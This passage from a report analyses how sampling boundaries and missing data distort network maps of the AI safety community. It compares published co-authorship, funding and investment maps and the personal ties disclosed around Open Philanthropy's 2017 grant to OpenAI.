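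Picking 50 people by group gives very different results. The movement members and lab staff, 50 people in total, have 223 ties among them, while the 50 academics have only 49. The three maps, all of the same size and from the same population, have densities of about 0.18, 0.07 and 0.04. Selecting a group raises density if its members are more likely to be tied to one another than people in the population are on average, and lowers it if they are less likely.

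Hsieh, Ko and colleagues (2018) point out in *Non-Randomly Sampled Networks* that observing fewer people lowers the average degree if the analyst cannot see ties to people outside the sample. An unrepresentative sample can raise or lower it, depending on who is missing. Real samples usually combine the two effects. A snowball sample, for example, tends to miss people who have few ties, which raises the average. The two effects then work against each other, and the analyst cannot easily predict which will be stronger.

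A partial list of the 100-person population can give misleading results. If the list contains all 20 movement members, a random half of the lab staff and a random fifth of the academics, it has 45 people, with about 137 ties among them on average. Their average degree is 6.1, close to the true 6.7, but their density is 0.14, about twice the true figure.

Hsieh and colleagues propose a correction that gives more weight to ties between groups that the sample covers poorly. In the example, each lab employee has a one-in-two chance of being on the list and each academic has a one-in-five chance. A tie between a lab employee and an academic therefore has a one-in-ten chance of appearing, so the analyst counts each one found as ten. Applying the same calculation to every pair of groups gives the full 337 ties on average.

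Hsieh and colleagues applied the correction to friendships in American schools and social ties in Indian villages, two datasets that economists use to estimate how networks affect behaviour. In many cases, ignoring the uneven coverage had made the estimated effects wrong by roughly 100% or more. But the method requires the analyst to know each group's true size and to assume that people within a group are missing at random. For AI safety, even the size of the whole field is uncertain by a factor of about two.

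### Deleting physicists and their papers

*Effects of missing data in social networks* (Kossinets, 2006) is the best-known test of how much an analyst can miss. It used data on 16,726 authors and 22,016 condensed matter physics papers that appeared in an online archive between 1995 and 1999. Kossinets treated this two-mode network as complete, deleted a random share of it, derived the ties between co-authors again and compared the results with the original values. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

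Kossinets simulated several kinds of error. One simulation deleted authors, as if the boundary had left people out. Another deleted papers, as if the boundary had left out some of the settings where people form ties. A third treated some people as if they had not answered a survey. They stay on the map because others name them, but any tie between two of them disappears.

The table shows how much could be missing before the error exceeded 10%, and whether the incomplete map gave too low or too high a value. Clustering is the chance that two people who share a contact are also tied to each other. Path length is the average number of steps between two people in the largest component.

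| Measure | Authors missing | Papers missing | Survey non-response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average degree | 10%, too low | 14%, too low | 30%, too low |
| Clustering | over 50% | 25%, too high | 35%, too low |
| Size of largest component | 8%, too low | 15%, too low | about 30%, too low |
| Path length | 30%, too high | 40%, too high | 50%, too high |

(For path length, the text of the paper gives a stricter limit of 20% for both authors and papers, which is the safer one to use.)

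When random authors are missing, the figure for average degree matches the calculation with names in a hat, where a map without 10% of the people has an average degree about 10% lower. Kossinets did not report density, but by the same argument it should stay roughly constant. If random papers are missing instead, density falls along with average degree, because the authors stay in the simulated network and the number of possible pairs does not change.

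The low tolerance for the largest component is less alarming than it looks because the measure counts the people in the component, so deleting 8% of authors removes about 8% of it directly. Only the remaining loss comes from people whom the deletions cut off from everyone else. The network does break apart when about 75% of authors or 90% of papers are deleted. Path length then drops sharply, because the largest component has become a small fragment in which everyone is close together. An analyst who looked only at path length could mistake this fragment for a compact community.

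The rise in clustering matters most for claims about cliques. Suppose a researcher writes one paper with two colleagues and another with two different people, and neither pair knows the other. Clustering in this group of five is 0.6. If the map-maker misses the second paper, only the first paper's three authors remain connected, and clustering rises to 1. A map of AI safety that covered only a few conferences would therefore tend to exaggerate how closed the field's circles are.

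Non-response has the opposite effect, and the two errors may partly cancel out. Kossinets notes that an analyst who fixes only one of them can make the estimate worse.

Surveys can also lose ties by limiting how many contacts people may name. The physicists had 5.69 co-authors on average. To keep the error in average degree within 10%, a survey would have had to allow eight or nine names if a tie counted when either person reported it, or about 31 if both had to report it. A survey that asked people in AI safety to name five colleagues would miss many of the best-connected people's ties, unless the colleagues they left out named them.

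### Redundancy

A network can lose some papers without losing any ties, because people often write several papers with the same co-authors. Kossinets measures this overlap as redundancy, 1 − z/(μν), where μ is the average number of papers per author, ν is the average number of authors per paper, and z is the average number of different co-authors per person. The product μν approximates how many co-authors each person would have if no two people wrote together more than once. If every pair of co-authors had written three papers together, redundancy would be 2/3.

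The physicists averaged 3.50 papers each and 2.66 authors per paper. Their redundancy was therefore 1 − 5.69/9.31, or about 0.39 (Kossinets gives 0.38).

In the simulation, the error in average degree passed 10% once about 14% of the papers were missing, although the formula suggests that nearly 40% could be missing without much effect on the network. The formula works best when all papers have close to the average number of authors, and the physicists' papers did not. A few large collaborations connected groups that otherwise had little contact, so losing one of those distorted the network far more than losing a typical paper.

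The physicists' network was also more sensitive to missing papers than random networks with the same numbers of authors and papers. Its largest component shrank by a tenth when 15% of papers were missing, compared with 35% in the random networks. Tests on artificial networks can therefore understate how much a boundary distorts a real one.

In AI safety, redundancy is probably high within organisations and low between them. Two colleagues at a nonprofit may share an employer, a grant and several papers, so a map-maker who misses one of these will still find the tie. Two organisations may be linked only by one shared board member. A map-maker who relied on the average redundancy across the whole map would miss this difference and be most overconfident about the ties between organisations, which brokerage depends on.

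### Which scores survive

Kossinets measured the overall properties of one large network. Smith and Moody (2013), in *Structural effects of network sampling coverage I*, removed people at random from 12 real networks and also checked the centrality scores. Degree, counted as the number of people who name someone as a contact, remained largely accurate, as did closeness, which is high for people who can reach others in few steps. Betweenness was quite sensitive to missing people, and so was Bonacich centralisation, which measures how far a few people dominate a score closely related to eigenvector centrality.

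This is awkward for the political debate about AI safety, because betweenness is the measure that best fits the critics' charge.

Smith and Moody found that measurements were generally more reliable for larger networks and for those centred on a few people, especially measurements of centrality. For cohesive networks, measurements of overall structure were reliable, but measurements of how strongly a few people dominated were not. If AI safety is as close-knit as its critics believe, an incomplete map could show this and still be a poor guide to who is at its centre.

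People are rarely missing from network data at random. Smith, Moody and Morgan (2017) repeated the exercise in *Network sampling coverage II* with central people more or less likely to be missing than others. The errors were worse when the missing people were more central. They were again large for Bonacich centrality but not for closeness. Distances between people were less reliable than counts of tie patterns among groups of three.

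The size of the error depends heavily on the network. According to the tutorial *Missing Network Data*, which uses both sets of results, a small network of people who name their friends can lose 20 to 25% of its members before the bias in closeness or distance reaches 0.25. The tutorial's example is a friendship network of 72 women in a sorority, with 14 treated as missing. If central women are slightly more likely to be missing, Smith and colleagues' online calculator predicts a bias of about 0.19 for distance. The actual drop in average closeness was from 0.15 to 0.11, about 27%.

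Analysts can sometimes partly correct for missing members. In the tutorial's sorority example, other women had named 13 of the 14 missing members as friends. Adding those 13 back and assuming that they returned every friendship gave a closeness of 0.157, very near the true value. Assuming that they returned none gave 0.089, which was worse than leaving them out. Anyone who adds a missing group to an AI safety map based on what others have disclosed about it needs to be careful about which further ties to assume.

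Leaving out a whole community may distort most people's centrality scores less than leaving out the same number of people at random. Martin (2020) found that centrality measures are often more robust when the missing people tend to belong to the same community. The 100-person population suggests why. Leaving out the academics removes 1.5 of the average lab employee's 9.3 ties, whereas leaving out a random half of the population would remove almost five. But R loses nine of 14 ties without the academics, so a map that omits one community can be accurate for most people and still be badly wrong about those who connect that community to the others.

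### Applying the results to AI safety

Maps of AI safety probably miss far more people than these results allow. Kossinets's limit for average degree was 10%, but a map built from the 2025 headcount's list would lack between a third and a half of technical researchers if the headcount missed as many as one of its readers suspected.

The omissions are not random either. An academic who does relevant work under another name is more likely to be missing from a list than an employee of a safety nonprofit, and probably has fewer ties to the people on it. Leaving such academics out will make the field look denser than it is, as in the 45-person sample above. Other omissions lower the measured density. Lab employees who cannot publish will be missing from a co-authorship map, and if they work closely with colleagues who do publish, the labs will look more loosely connected than they are. *Centrality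 in complex networks under incomplete data* (Shvydun, 2025) tests missing and extra ties rather than missing people, but it notes that researchers often assume errors are random when errors in real data are not.

The percentages in the table also come from a field more than ten times the size of AI safety, and they describe joint papers, not grants, jobs or board seats. Kossinets warned that findings from one case and a set of random networks might not apply elsewhere. The directions of the errors are more likely to apply to AI safety than their sizes. For example, missing papers should make AI safety look too clustered for the same reason they did in physics, but nobody knows whether the limit would be 25%.

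A map-maker can estimate how much missing people distort the centrality scores on a particular map by removing more people from it. Martin and Niemeyer (2019), in *Influence of measurement errors on networks*, propose assuming that some share of people is missing, removing the same share again from the observed map, recalculating everyone's centrality and repeating this many times. The method relies on earlier experiments in which removing 20% of ties did about twice as much damage as removing 10%. The effect of the second removal is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of the original loss, which the analyst cannot see.

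The result is a correlation between the old and new rankings. If no two people have equal scores, a correlation of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs keep their order. In tests on networks whose true structure was known, the estimates were usually good when about 10% of the data were missing. With 30% missing, they still worked for degree but were less reliable in small or sparse networks, particularly for eigenvector centrality. The method is therefore near or beyond its limits for a map that might lack a third of the field.

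It also cannot reveal a population that was never on the map. If a map included only movement members and lab staff, S would nearly always stay ahead of R, even over a thousand rounds of deleting people, because none of R's nine academic contacts would be on it.

The only remedy for that is to look outside the boundary. Kossinets suggests doing so for studies of a single organisation. The analyst finds the longest of the shortest paths between its members, then follows other relevant ties outwards for the same number of steps and recalculates the results. If they barely change, the boundary was good enough. Kossinets's example of a study that needed this check was a map of romantic relationships at an American high school, where more than half of the relationships pupils reported were with people outside the school.

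Following every tie for several steps would be impractical in AI safety, since it could soon take in much of machine learning and many people in Washington policy. A simpler method is to add one neighbouring group at a time and stop when the answer to the map-maker's question no longer changes. In the 100-person population, the map of movement members and lab staff would fail this test for both density and centrality, because adding the academics cuts density from 0.18 to 0.07 and puts R ahead of S.

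## What published maps found under different boundaries

Published studies of the AI safety community have covered anywhere from 200 hand-picked papers to more than 50,000 articles. Their findings seem to conflict. One describes a connected community and another a divided one, and Anthropic ranks at the top of one map and well down another. Where each study drew its boundary explains only some of these differences. The type of tie and the way researchers record affiliations also matter, and a few of the most striking results would appear in almost any network.

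### Two hundred hand-picked papers

The co-authorship study that described AI safety as a "trading zone" used the narrowest boundary. The Columbia University students who made it took a realist approach, looking for the papers that practitioners regard as the canon. They started with landmark papers and found more by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then checked their choices against four expert reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the recommended materials of Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. This produced 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

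For ties between people, the students used the correction explained earlier for papers with many authors. For ties between institutions, they gave each joint paper a weight of ln(1 + a × b), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each institution, so a collaboration counts as stronger when several people on both sides take part. A ten-author paper weighs 3.3 if each institution supplied five authors, but 2.3 if one supplied nine.

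More than 95% of authors and 95.6% of institutions belonged to a single connected component. Elite universities had the highest eigenvector centrality. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind contributed to more of the papers than any other institutions but ranked much lower in centrality. The students concluded that the labs' research is comparatively insular.

The size of the largest component partly reflects how the students found papers. They searched for further work by prominent researchers, which makes shared authors likely. The papers average at least nine authors each, so one shared author can join two large groups.

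Their finding about brokers has a similar problem. Fewer than 10% of authors had different affiliations on different papers, yet they made up over 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile for betweenness. A quarter of the 1,815 authors is about 450 people, and 60% of that is about 270, but fewer than about 180 authors had different affiliations. The figures are compatible only if far fewer than a quarter of authors are above the 75th percentile, which can happen when most authors have the same score.

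That score is almost certainly zero. An author with one paper in the collection always has a betweenness of zero, because all of that author's contacts are already tied to one another. The finding therefore largely compares people who wrote several papers with people who wrote one, and those who wrote several also had more chances to list a second employer. Comparing only authors with two or more papers would show whether moving between institutions makes someone a broker.

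### Objections from readers

The students published their network to invite corrections. One commenter thought 200 papers were too few and pointed to fellowship programmes such as MATS, which alone had contributed to about 185. The commenter estimated that adding the papers listed by MATS and similar groups would bring the total to between 400 and 500.

The same commenter suspected that fellowships explained why universities looked so central. These programmes use mentors from other institutions, and fellows may list the university where they study as their affiliation. The students agreed that this could distort the result and said they would check how often it happened.

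The way papers are credited can greatly change an organisation's count. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026, and identified 2,328 as AI safety papers. Crediting each paper to the organisation that seemed to have led it put MATS first with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Counting every affiliation gave DeepMind 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

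Both counts cover the same papers, so the boundary cannot explain the change. The rule for choosing a lead organisation was stricter for companies. A fellowship programme could qualify if the acknowledgments mentioned it, but a company qualified only if its own authors led the paper.

Another commenter, Josh L, objected that the students had let insiders define the canon. About 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the students' 200 papers, and even a strict selection from those would give a much larger and different population. Anna Thieser, one of the students, replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and asked whom to add for balance.

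The students considered using citations but found them harder to interpret than co-authorship. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and a citation can express disagreement, whereas co-authors have publicly agreed to put their names to the same work. They also avoided choosing papers by keyword because they feared this would distort the picture of a fragmented field.

They promised a follow-up with corrected networks and said they eventually planned to compare their results with a larger collection. Thieser also wanted a comparison with another field, such as blockchain design. That would help show whether AI safety is unusually well connected, which the 95% figure alone can't show. All the figures here come from the version they released for comment.

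### Six thousand conference papers

Roytburg and Miller, who compared AI safety with AI ethics, started from places of publication rather than people. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. A search for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms narrowed these to 11,831. They then used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, and kept the 6,442 whose main topic was AI safety or AI ethics.

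The second filter, a language model, was needed to remove the many irrelevant papers that the keywords matched. In a test on 225 papers of known type, the keywords caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, with false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model could not recover relevant papers that the keywords had missed.

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which researchers post on sites such as arXiv before peer review. They argued that preprints may not represent a research community well and that many later appear at conferences, so the same work could count twice. They also saw no practical way to find all relevant preprints without following connections between authors, which would distort a study of those connections. The students' searches for prominent researchers carry the same risk.

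But conferences miss much of what the safety community produces. Among its 2,328 safety papers, the 2026 conference count found only nine on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. It found five on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the problem. According to the paper, a large part of safety research appears as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts.

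Roytburg and Miller also removed everyone with only one paper in their collection, which cut the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564. This raised the share of authors whose work mixed safety and ethics terms from 18% to 51%. It did not break any paths between the remaining authors, since people with one paper are never on a shortest path between two others.

### How divided are safety and ethics?

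A paper whose keywords match only safety terms counts as pure safety, one whose keywords match only ethics terms counts as pure ethics, and any other paper counts as mixed. Authors get their labels the same way, from all their papers combined.

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of ties are within a group, and describe these as collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on safety or on ethics. That is hard to reconcile with a network in which half the authors are mixed. Their other figures suggest that the tie counts had no mixed category. Of the ties involving safety authors, 73.5% were with other safety authors, and the equivalent for ethics authors was 68.2%. All three percentages fit a network where, out of every 100 ties, 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each.

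The 17 ties between groups also cannot join a pure safety author to a pure ethics author, because their joint paper would have to contain only safety terms and only ethics terms. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned at least some mixed authors to one side for this calculation. The 83.1% applies to authors who lean towards safety or ethics, many of whom have done some of both.

If co-authors ignored the division, about 51 of every 100 ties would still fall within a group, so the observed 83 is well above chance. But the labelling creates part of the difference, because a pure safety paper moves all its authors towards the safety label and so makes co-authors look alike. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the authors' labels at random, but this also breaks the link between a paper and its authors' labels, so the test cannot measure this effect. A better test would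 shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

Removing authors with only one paper probably lowered the share of in-group ties. Two people whose only paper is one they wrote together always get the same label, so keeping them would have raised the share above 83.1%.

### Deleting the best-connected authors

Roytburg and Miller next removed the authors with the most ties. The share of ties within groups rose from 83.1% to 85.8% without the top 100 authors, and to 90.7% without the top 400. This is good evidence that well-connected authors' ties cross between the groups more often than other authors' ties do.

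The evidence that a small elite controls contact between the groups is much weaker. The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, but the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels. The real labels add only about five percentage points because people with many co-authors are on a large share of the shortest paths between almost any two sets of authors.

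Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between the groups fragile, because the top 1% of authors carry none of these paths once the 100 best-connected authors are removed. But removing those 100 takes out essentially the whole top 1%, so their share would fall to zero in any network. It also fell to zero in both of Roytburg and Miller's randomised comparison networks, one with shuffled labels and the other with random ties but the same number of ties for each author.

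Using the top 5% of authors, about 230 people, makes the comparison fairer. The table gives their share of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors.

| Authors deleted | Real network | Shuffled labels | Random ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Their share falls by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with random ties. Roytburg and Miller write that the real network decays much faster than the randomised ones, but these figures don't show that.

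Distances between authors are better evidence of a divide. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random, so the separation is real but moderate. The share was slightly lower for pairs of ethics authors, at 15.0%, so some of the distance reflects how scattered ethics researchers are among themselves.

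### Much broader definitions

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts far more research as AI safety. In *How we define AI safety tools*, ETO includes any research focused on making AI systems do their job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects, which covers bias, explainability and robustness as well as alignment. The definition generally excludes privacy research and is less likely to include work on public policy, so many of the people in the political dispute would not qualify. ETO tested the definition by having staff label articles, then trained a classifier to apply it to English-language AI research.

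ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. A later edition of the data, ETO's *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024 and ranks Carnegie Mellon University first with 646 articles and Tsinghua University second with 588. The ten most productive companies include Bosch, Nvidia and Baidu, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the organisations most prominent in the political debate. A map that used this boundary would cover a worldwide engineering literature in which those two companies have only a small place.

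Even one organisation's figures can shift without any change in the field. The share of articles with an American author fell from 30% in the earlier edition to 21% in the later one, and the number fell from about 13,500 to 11,829. But ETO also reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total, and the drop must come from changes in the data. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of authors' affiliations and a new classification of research fields, both of which could have contributed.

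A broad boundary also changes what the subject looks like. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped terms from peer-reviewed safety papers, linking any two that appeared in the same title or abstract. The terms formed four clusters, including one on the safe control of agents in uncertain environments and another on standard machine learning methods such as random forests. The paper concludes that AI safety is a natural extension of traditional safety engineering. That fairly describes the literature it covers, but the map's nodes are terms, so it cannot show who works with whom.

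Broad and narrow boundaries can also give very different impressions of a funder. In the 2026 conference count, 120 safety papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy, more than ten times as many as acknowledged any other philanthropic funder. The analysts could read roughly 2,300 safety papers in full, and about 600 of these had a link to an organisation or funder on the analysts' list of the safety ecosystem. Open Philanthropy therefore supported about a fifth of the ecosystem's 600 papers but only about a twentieth of all 2,300.

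Both figures may be too low, because the search covered only first pages and acknowledgments and missed around 10% of organisational affiliations. The trend is easier to trust. The share of safety papers with a link to the ecosystem fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the recent growth in conference research on AI safety has come from people outside the organisations that maps of the community usually include.

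### Maps of organisations and money

None of these studies records grants or jobs as ties between organisations, the connections critics of AI safety care about most. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mapped the funding and staff links around the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that had published an open letter saying AI companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. The map connects these organisations to AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism and the billionaires who fund those charities.

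According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among all of them. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and directed the AI programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman also cites Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Hedley was a research fellow, as an academic body with effective altruist funding. ETO, which counts AI safety research, is part of that centre, so it would itself appear on some maps of the community.

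The forum's membership list is a sound way to choose the evaluators because it does not depend on who funds them. But Bak-Coleman chose the rest of the map by the kind of connection under investigation, so a government grant or a donor with no link to effective altruism would have no obvious place on it. The map can show that an evaluator has received money from these charities, but not how much of its budget they provide. Bak-Coleman says the map is not exhaustive, and links each connection to a source so readers can check it.

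The size of a grant matters as much as its existence. An older diagram of AI safety donations drew every donor's ties in the same way. Readers complained that it gave Open Philanthropy the same prominence as an individual who had given perhaps a thousandth as much, and that it made this individual seem to dominate the field. The ties were correct, and matching each line's width to the amount of money, as some readers suggested, would have fixed the misleading impression.

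Ranking organisations by investment ties gives a different order. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers the whole AI industry and includes a network of investments from the first half of 2026. The network leaves out individual people and shows 24 leading organisations and their immediate contacts. Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI have the most ties. Anthropic's position on a map of joint papers is therefore a poor guide to its position on a map of investments.

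### Which differences come from the boundary

| Map or count | What it includes | Period | Ties | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Columbia students' network | Papers that practitioners treat as the canon | 2015–2025 | Joint papers | 200 papers, 1,815 authors | Over 95% of authors in one component |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety and ethics papers at 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | Joint papers | 6,442 papers, 4,564 authors after removals | 83.1% of ties within a group |
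| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Safety papers at three conferences | 2019–2026 | None | 2,328 papers | About three-quarters have no identified link to the safety ecosystem |
| ETO | English-language research under a broad definition | 2019–2024 | None | About 56,000 articles | Universities publish the most |
| Bak-Coleman | Evaluators, AI companies, charities and billionaires | Past and present links | Funding and jobs | Twelve evaluators and their connections | Money and staff connect the groups |
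| *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* | The AI industry | January–June 2026 | Investments | 24 organisations and their contacts | Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI have the most ties |

Different boundaries clearly explain much of the difference in size between the maps. Two of the studies cover ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and their counts for these conferences are the closest to a controlled comparison. Roytburg and Miller kept 2,046 papers from the three conferences. The 2026 count has at most 1,320 for the same years, largely because it puts ethics, fairness, truthfulness and explainability in separate categories. The two teams also used different language models and instructions, so the boundary may not explain the whole gap.

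The students saw a connected community and Roytburg and Miller saw a divided one because they measured different things, not because of the boundary. Both results can be true of one network. In the nine-person example, 12 of the 14 ties (86%) are within an organisation, yet everyone belongs to the same component. The two studies also compared different groups, since Roytburg and Miller looked for a divide between safety and ethics, while the students compared universities, companies and nonprofits.

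The labs wrote more of the students' 200 papers than any other institution, but universities lead in ETO's data. The boundary explains part of this difference, because a canon favours influential papers, many of them from the labs, while a broad definition brings in thousands of academic articles on subjects such as robustness and bias. The choice of years probably contributes too, since Anthropic did not exist until 2021 and ETO's data end in 2024.

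Anthropic's rank changes more because of the type of tie than because of the boundary, since both the students' map and the investment map include the company. It ranks at the top of the investment map and lower on the students' map, where ties are joint papers. The comparison is imperfect because the students ranked institutions by eigenvector centrality, while the investment map ranks them by degree.

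Measuring the effect of the boundary alone would require changing the list of papers while keeping the years, ties, affiliation rules and measures the same. The students could add the missing fellowship papers and recalculate every institution's centrality. If universities were still more central than the labs in a list of 400 or 500 papers, the choice of canon would be a much less likely explanation for their lead.

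## Personal ties that public records leave out

None of the maps compared above records marriages, shared housing or unpaid advising. Nobody keeps a list of these or other personal ties, such as kinship, unmarried partnership and close friendship. Some appear in tax returns, prospectuses or newspapers, but each of these sources covers only certain people.

A hidden tie is a real tie that is missing from the records used to make a map. It need not be a secret. For example, a couple can talk openly about their marriage, but it is still a hidden tie if the map is built from grant records that don't mention it.

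### Marriage and kinship

Governments register marriages, but the records name the spouses without listing where they work. The United States has no national marriage index to compare with a list of AI safety staff, and California lets couples choose a confidential licence, which closes the record to the public. Researchers mapping the community therefore depend mostly on rules that require organisations and officials to report family connections.

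Most American nonprofits have to publish an annual tax return, Form 990. On it, they must name any officers, directors, trustees or key employees (roughly, highly paid senior managers) who have a family or business relationship with each other. Family includes spouses, parents, siblings, children and the spouses of siblings. The nonprofit can describe a family tie simply as a "family relationship", so readers may not learn whether two directors are married or siblings.

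The question covers only ties among leaders of the same organisation. If the director of a grant-making nonprofit is married to the director of a group it funds, both organisations can truthfully answer no. Schedule L of the same return covers some loans, grants and business deals with insiders and their relatives, but an ordinary grant to a charity where a relative works usually would not appear there. The definition of family excludes engaged and unmarried couples. Some large donors give through private foundations, which file a different return, or through limited liability companies, which do not have to publish one.

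Senior US officials file public reports that list their assets and sources of income, along with those of their spouse and dependent children. A report can show that an official's spouse owns shares in an AI company or draws a salary from one, though it need not name the spouse. It does not cover siblings, parents or an unmarried partner. Many of the junior officials who work on AI policy file a confidential report or none.

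Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose family relationships among their directors and executive officers. They must also report transactions above $120,000, including employment, in which a close relative of one of these people has a material interest. These rules matter more for AI safety now that Anthropic, a leading lab, has filed to sell shares. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Dario Amodei sits on the board and his sister Daniela chairs it. The siblings and their five co-founders will initially be the only members of a company with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to Anthropic's shareholders.

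A company's prospectus is a good source for family ties among its leaders. It would not show that the head of an AI company had a sibling who ran a think tank that wrote about the company, unless money passed between them.

The marriages that are easiest to find may also be the least informative. *Empire of AI* (2025) describes how Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, the former journalist Cari Tuna, set up Good Ventures to give away most of their fortune. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) also names both as co-founders of Open Philanthropy. A map of these institutions would already connect the couple twice, so adding their marriage would change little. Kossinets measured this redundancy among physicists who wrote several papers together. A marriage between employees of two separate organisations may be the only link between them,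 and none of these forms is designed to find it.

### Housing, friendship and advice

Shared housing is harder to trace. Property deeds list owners but not tenants, and leases are private. Address records can show that two people have used the same address, but not always that they lived there at the same time. Searching these records for housemates would also be intrusive.

Most public information about the Bay Area's group houses, where several adults share a home, comes from journalists. A 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report carried by To Vima describes one in San Francisco where Dario Amodei, then an AI researcher at Google, lived in 2016. He shared it with his sister Daniela, who worked at the payments company Stripe, and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and a friend of Daniela Amodei's from Stripe, began spending time at the house.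 He had tried and failed to recruit Dario Amodei and another housemate for OpenAI's founding team in 2015.

A map of employers in 2016 would have placed these four people in four unrelated organisations. Many of the details reached the public only ten years later, because the people involved had come to run some of the world's most valuable companies. Journalists have much less reason to investigate an ordinary researcher's living arrangements, so one well-reported house is poor evidence of how common such houses are in AI safety.

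Data on houses is two-mode, like data on papers and boards, so a large house needs the same kind of correction as a paper with many authors. Residents also come and go, so a map-maker needs to know when each person lived there.

Friendship leaves even less trace. Employment histories would show that Brockman and Daniela Amodei both worked at Stripe, but they would show the same link between either of them and any other Stripe employee. Their friendship is on the public record because reporters described it. Friendship also has no accepted threshold, whereas a marriage or a tenancy has a fairly clear beginning and end.

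Paid advice is partly visible because Form 990 lists a nonprofit's five highest-paid contractors if they received more than $100,000. Many organisations also name a formal advisory board on their websites, and acknowledgements in academic papers name people who commented on a draft. These sources don't record informal advice, such as someone telling a funder over dinner which applicants are good.

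Funders have reason to ask about all these ties, because a grant-maker who lives with an applicant or takes advice from one may have a conflict of interest. For a few years, Open Philanthropy publicly disclosed some of these ties.

### The OpenAI grant of March 2017

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. According to *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy expected to benefit mainly from a partnership with OpenAI rather than simply from funding its work. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

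The explanation mentions that "some informal relationships already exist" between the two staffs, and lists them as an advantage because they would help the organisations communicate. The details appear near the end. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication.

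A map built from grant records and board lists would show two ties linking the funder or its staff to OpenAI: the $30 million grant and Karnofsky's board seat. The disclosure adds seven ties.

| Kind of tie | Between whom | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Open Philanthropy and Dario Amodei; Open Philanthropy and Christiano | 2 |
| Shared housing | Karnofsky and Dario Amodei; Karnofsky and Christiano; Dario Amodei and Christiano | 3 |
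| Engagement | Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei | 1 |
| Kinship | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | 1 |

The two advising ties and Karnofsky's ties to his two housemates make up four of the seven, and they directly connect the funder's side with OpenAI's. The engagement and the sibling tie connect the two sides only when combined, through Daniela Amodei, who worked for neither organisation at the time. A map limited to the staff of the funder and the grantee would omit her and both ties. The last tie, between housemates Dario Amodei and Christiano, adds no new connection if the map already links colleagues.

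The number of personal ties depends on a few decisions that a map-maker should write down. Open Philanthropy does not say whether it paid its technical advisers. If it did, the two advising ties are professional, and the disclosure adds five personal ties instead of seven.

The number of housemates is also uncertain. Mathews and Goldman report that Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei lived with her brother while they were engaged. If she was living in the house in March 2017, it had at least four residents and six pairs of housemates. Two of the three extra pairs are already in the table as an engagement and a sibling tie. The third is her and Christiano, and a careful map-maker would leave it out unless a source placed both of them in the house at the same time.

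Almost none of this would have appeared on the official forms. An engagement does not count as a family relationship on Form 990, and the form has no question about housemates. The grants database would have shown an amount, a date and a recipient.

The advising ties are the most obviously relevant to the grant. Open Philanthropy regarded OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best met its criteria for a close partnership, and said it based this judgement largely on its technical advisers' views. It did not say which advisers it meant or how much weight it gave each. The disclosure shows that the ties existed, but not whether they affected the decision.

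### The same people after 2017

Several of the 2017 ties have since ended or changed. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Daniela Amodei moved from Stripe to OpenAI, then left with her brother in late 2020 to found Anthropic with several colleagues. She and Karnofsky had married by then. On a map of organisations, their relationship would have linked Open Philanthropy to Stripe, then OpenAI, then Anthropic as she changed jobs.

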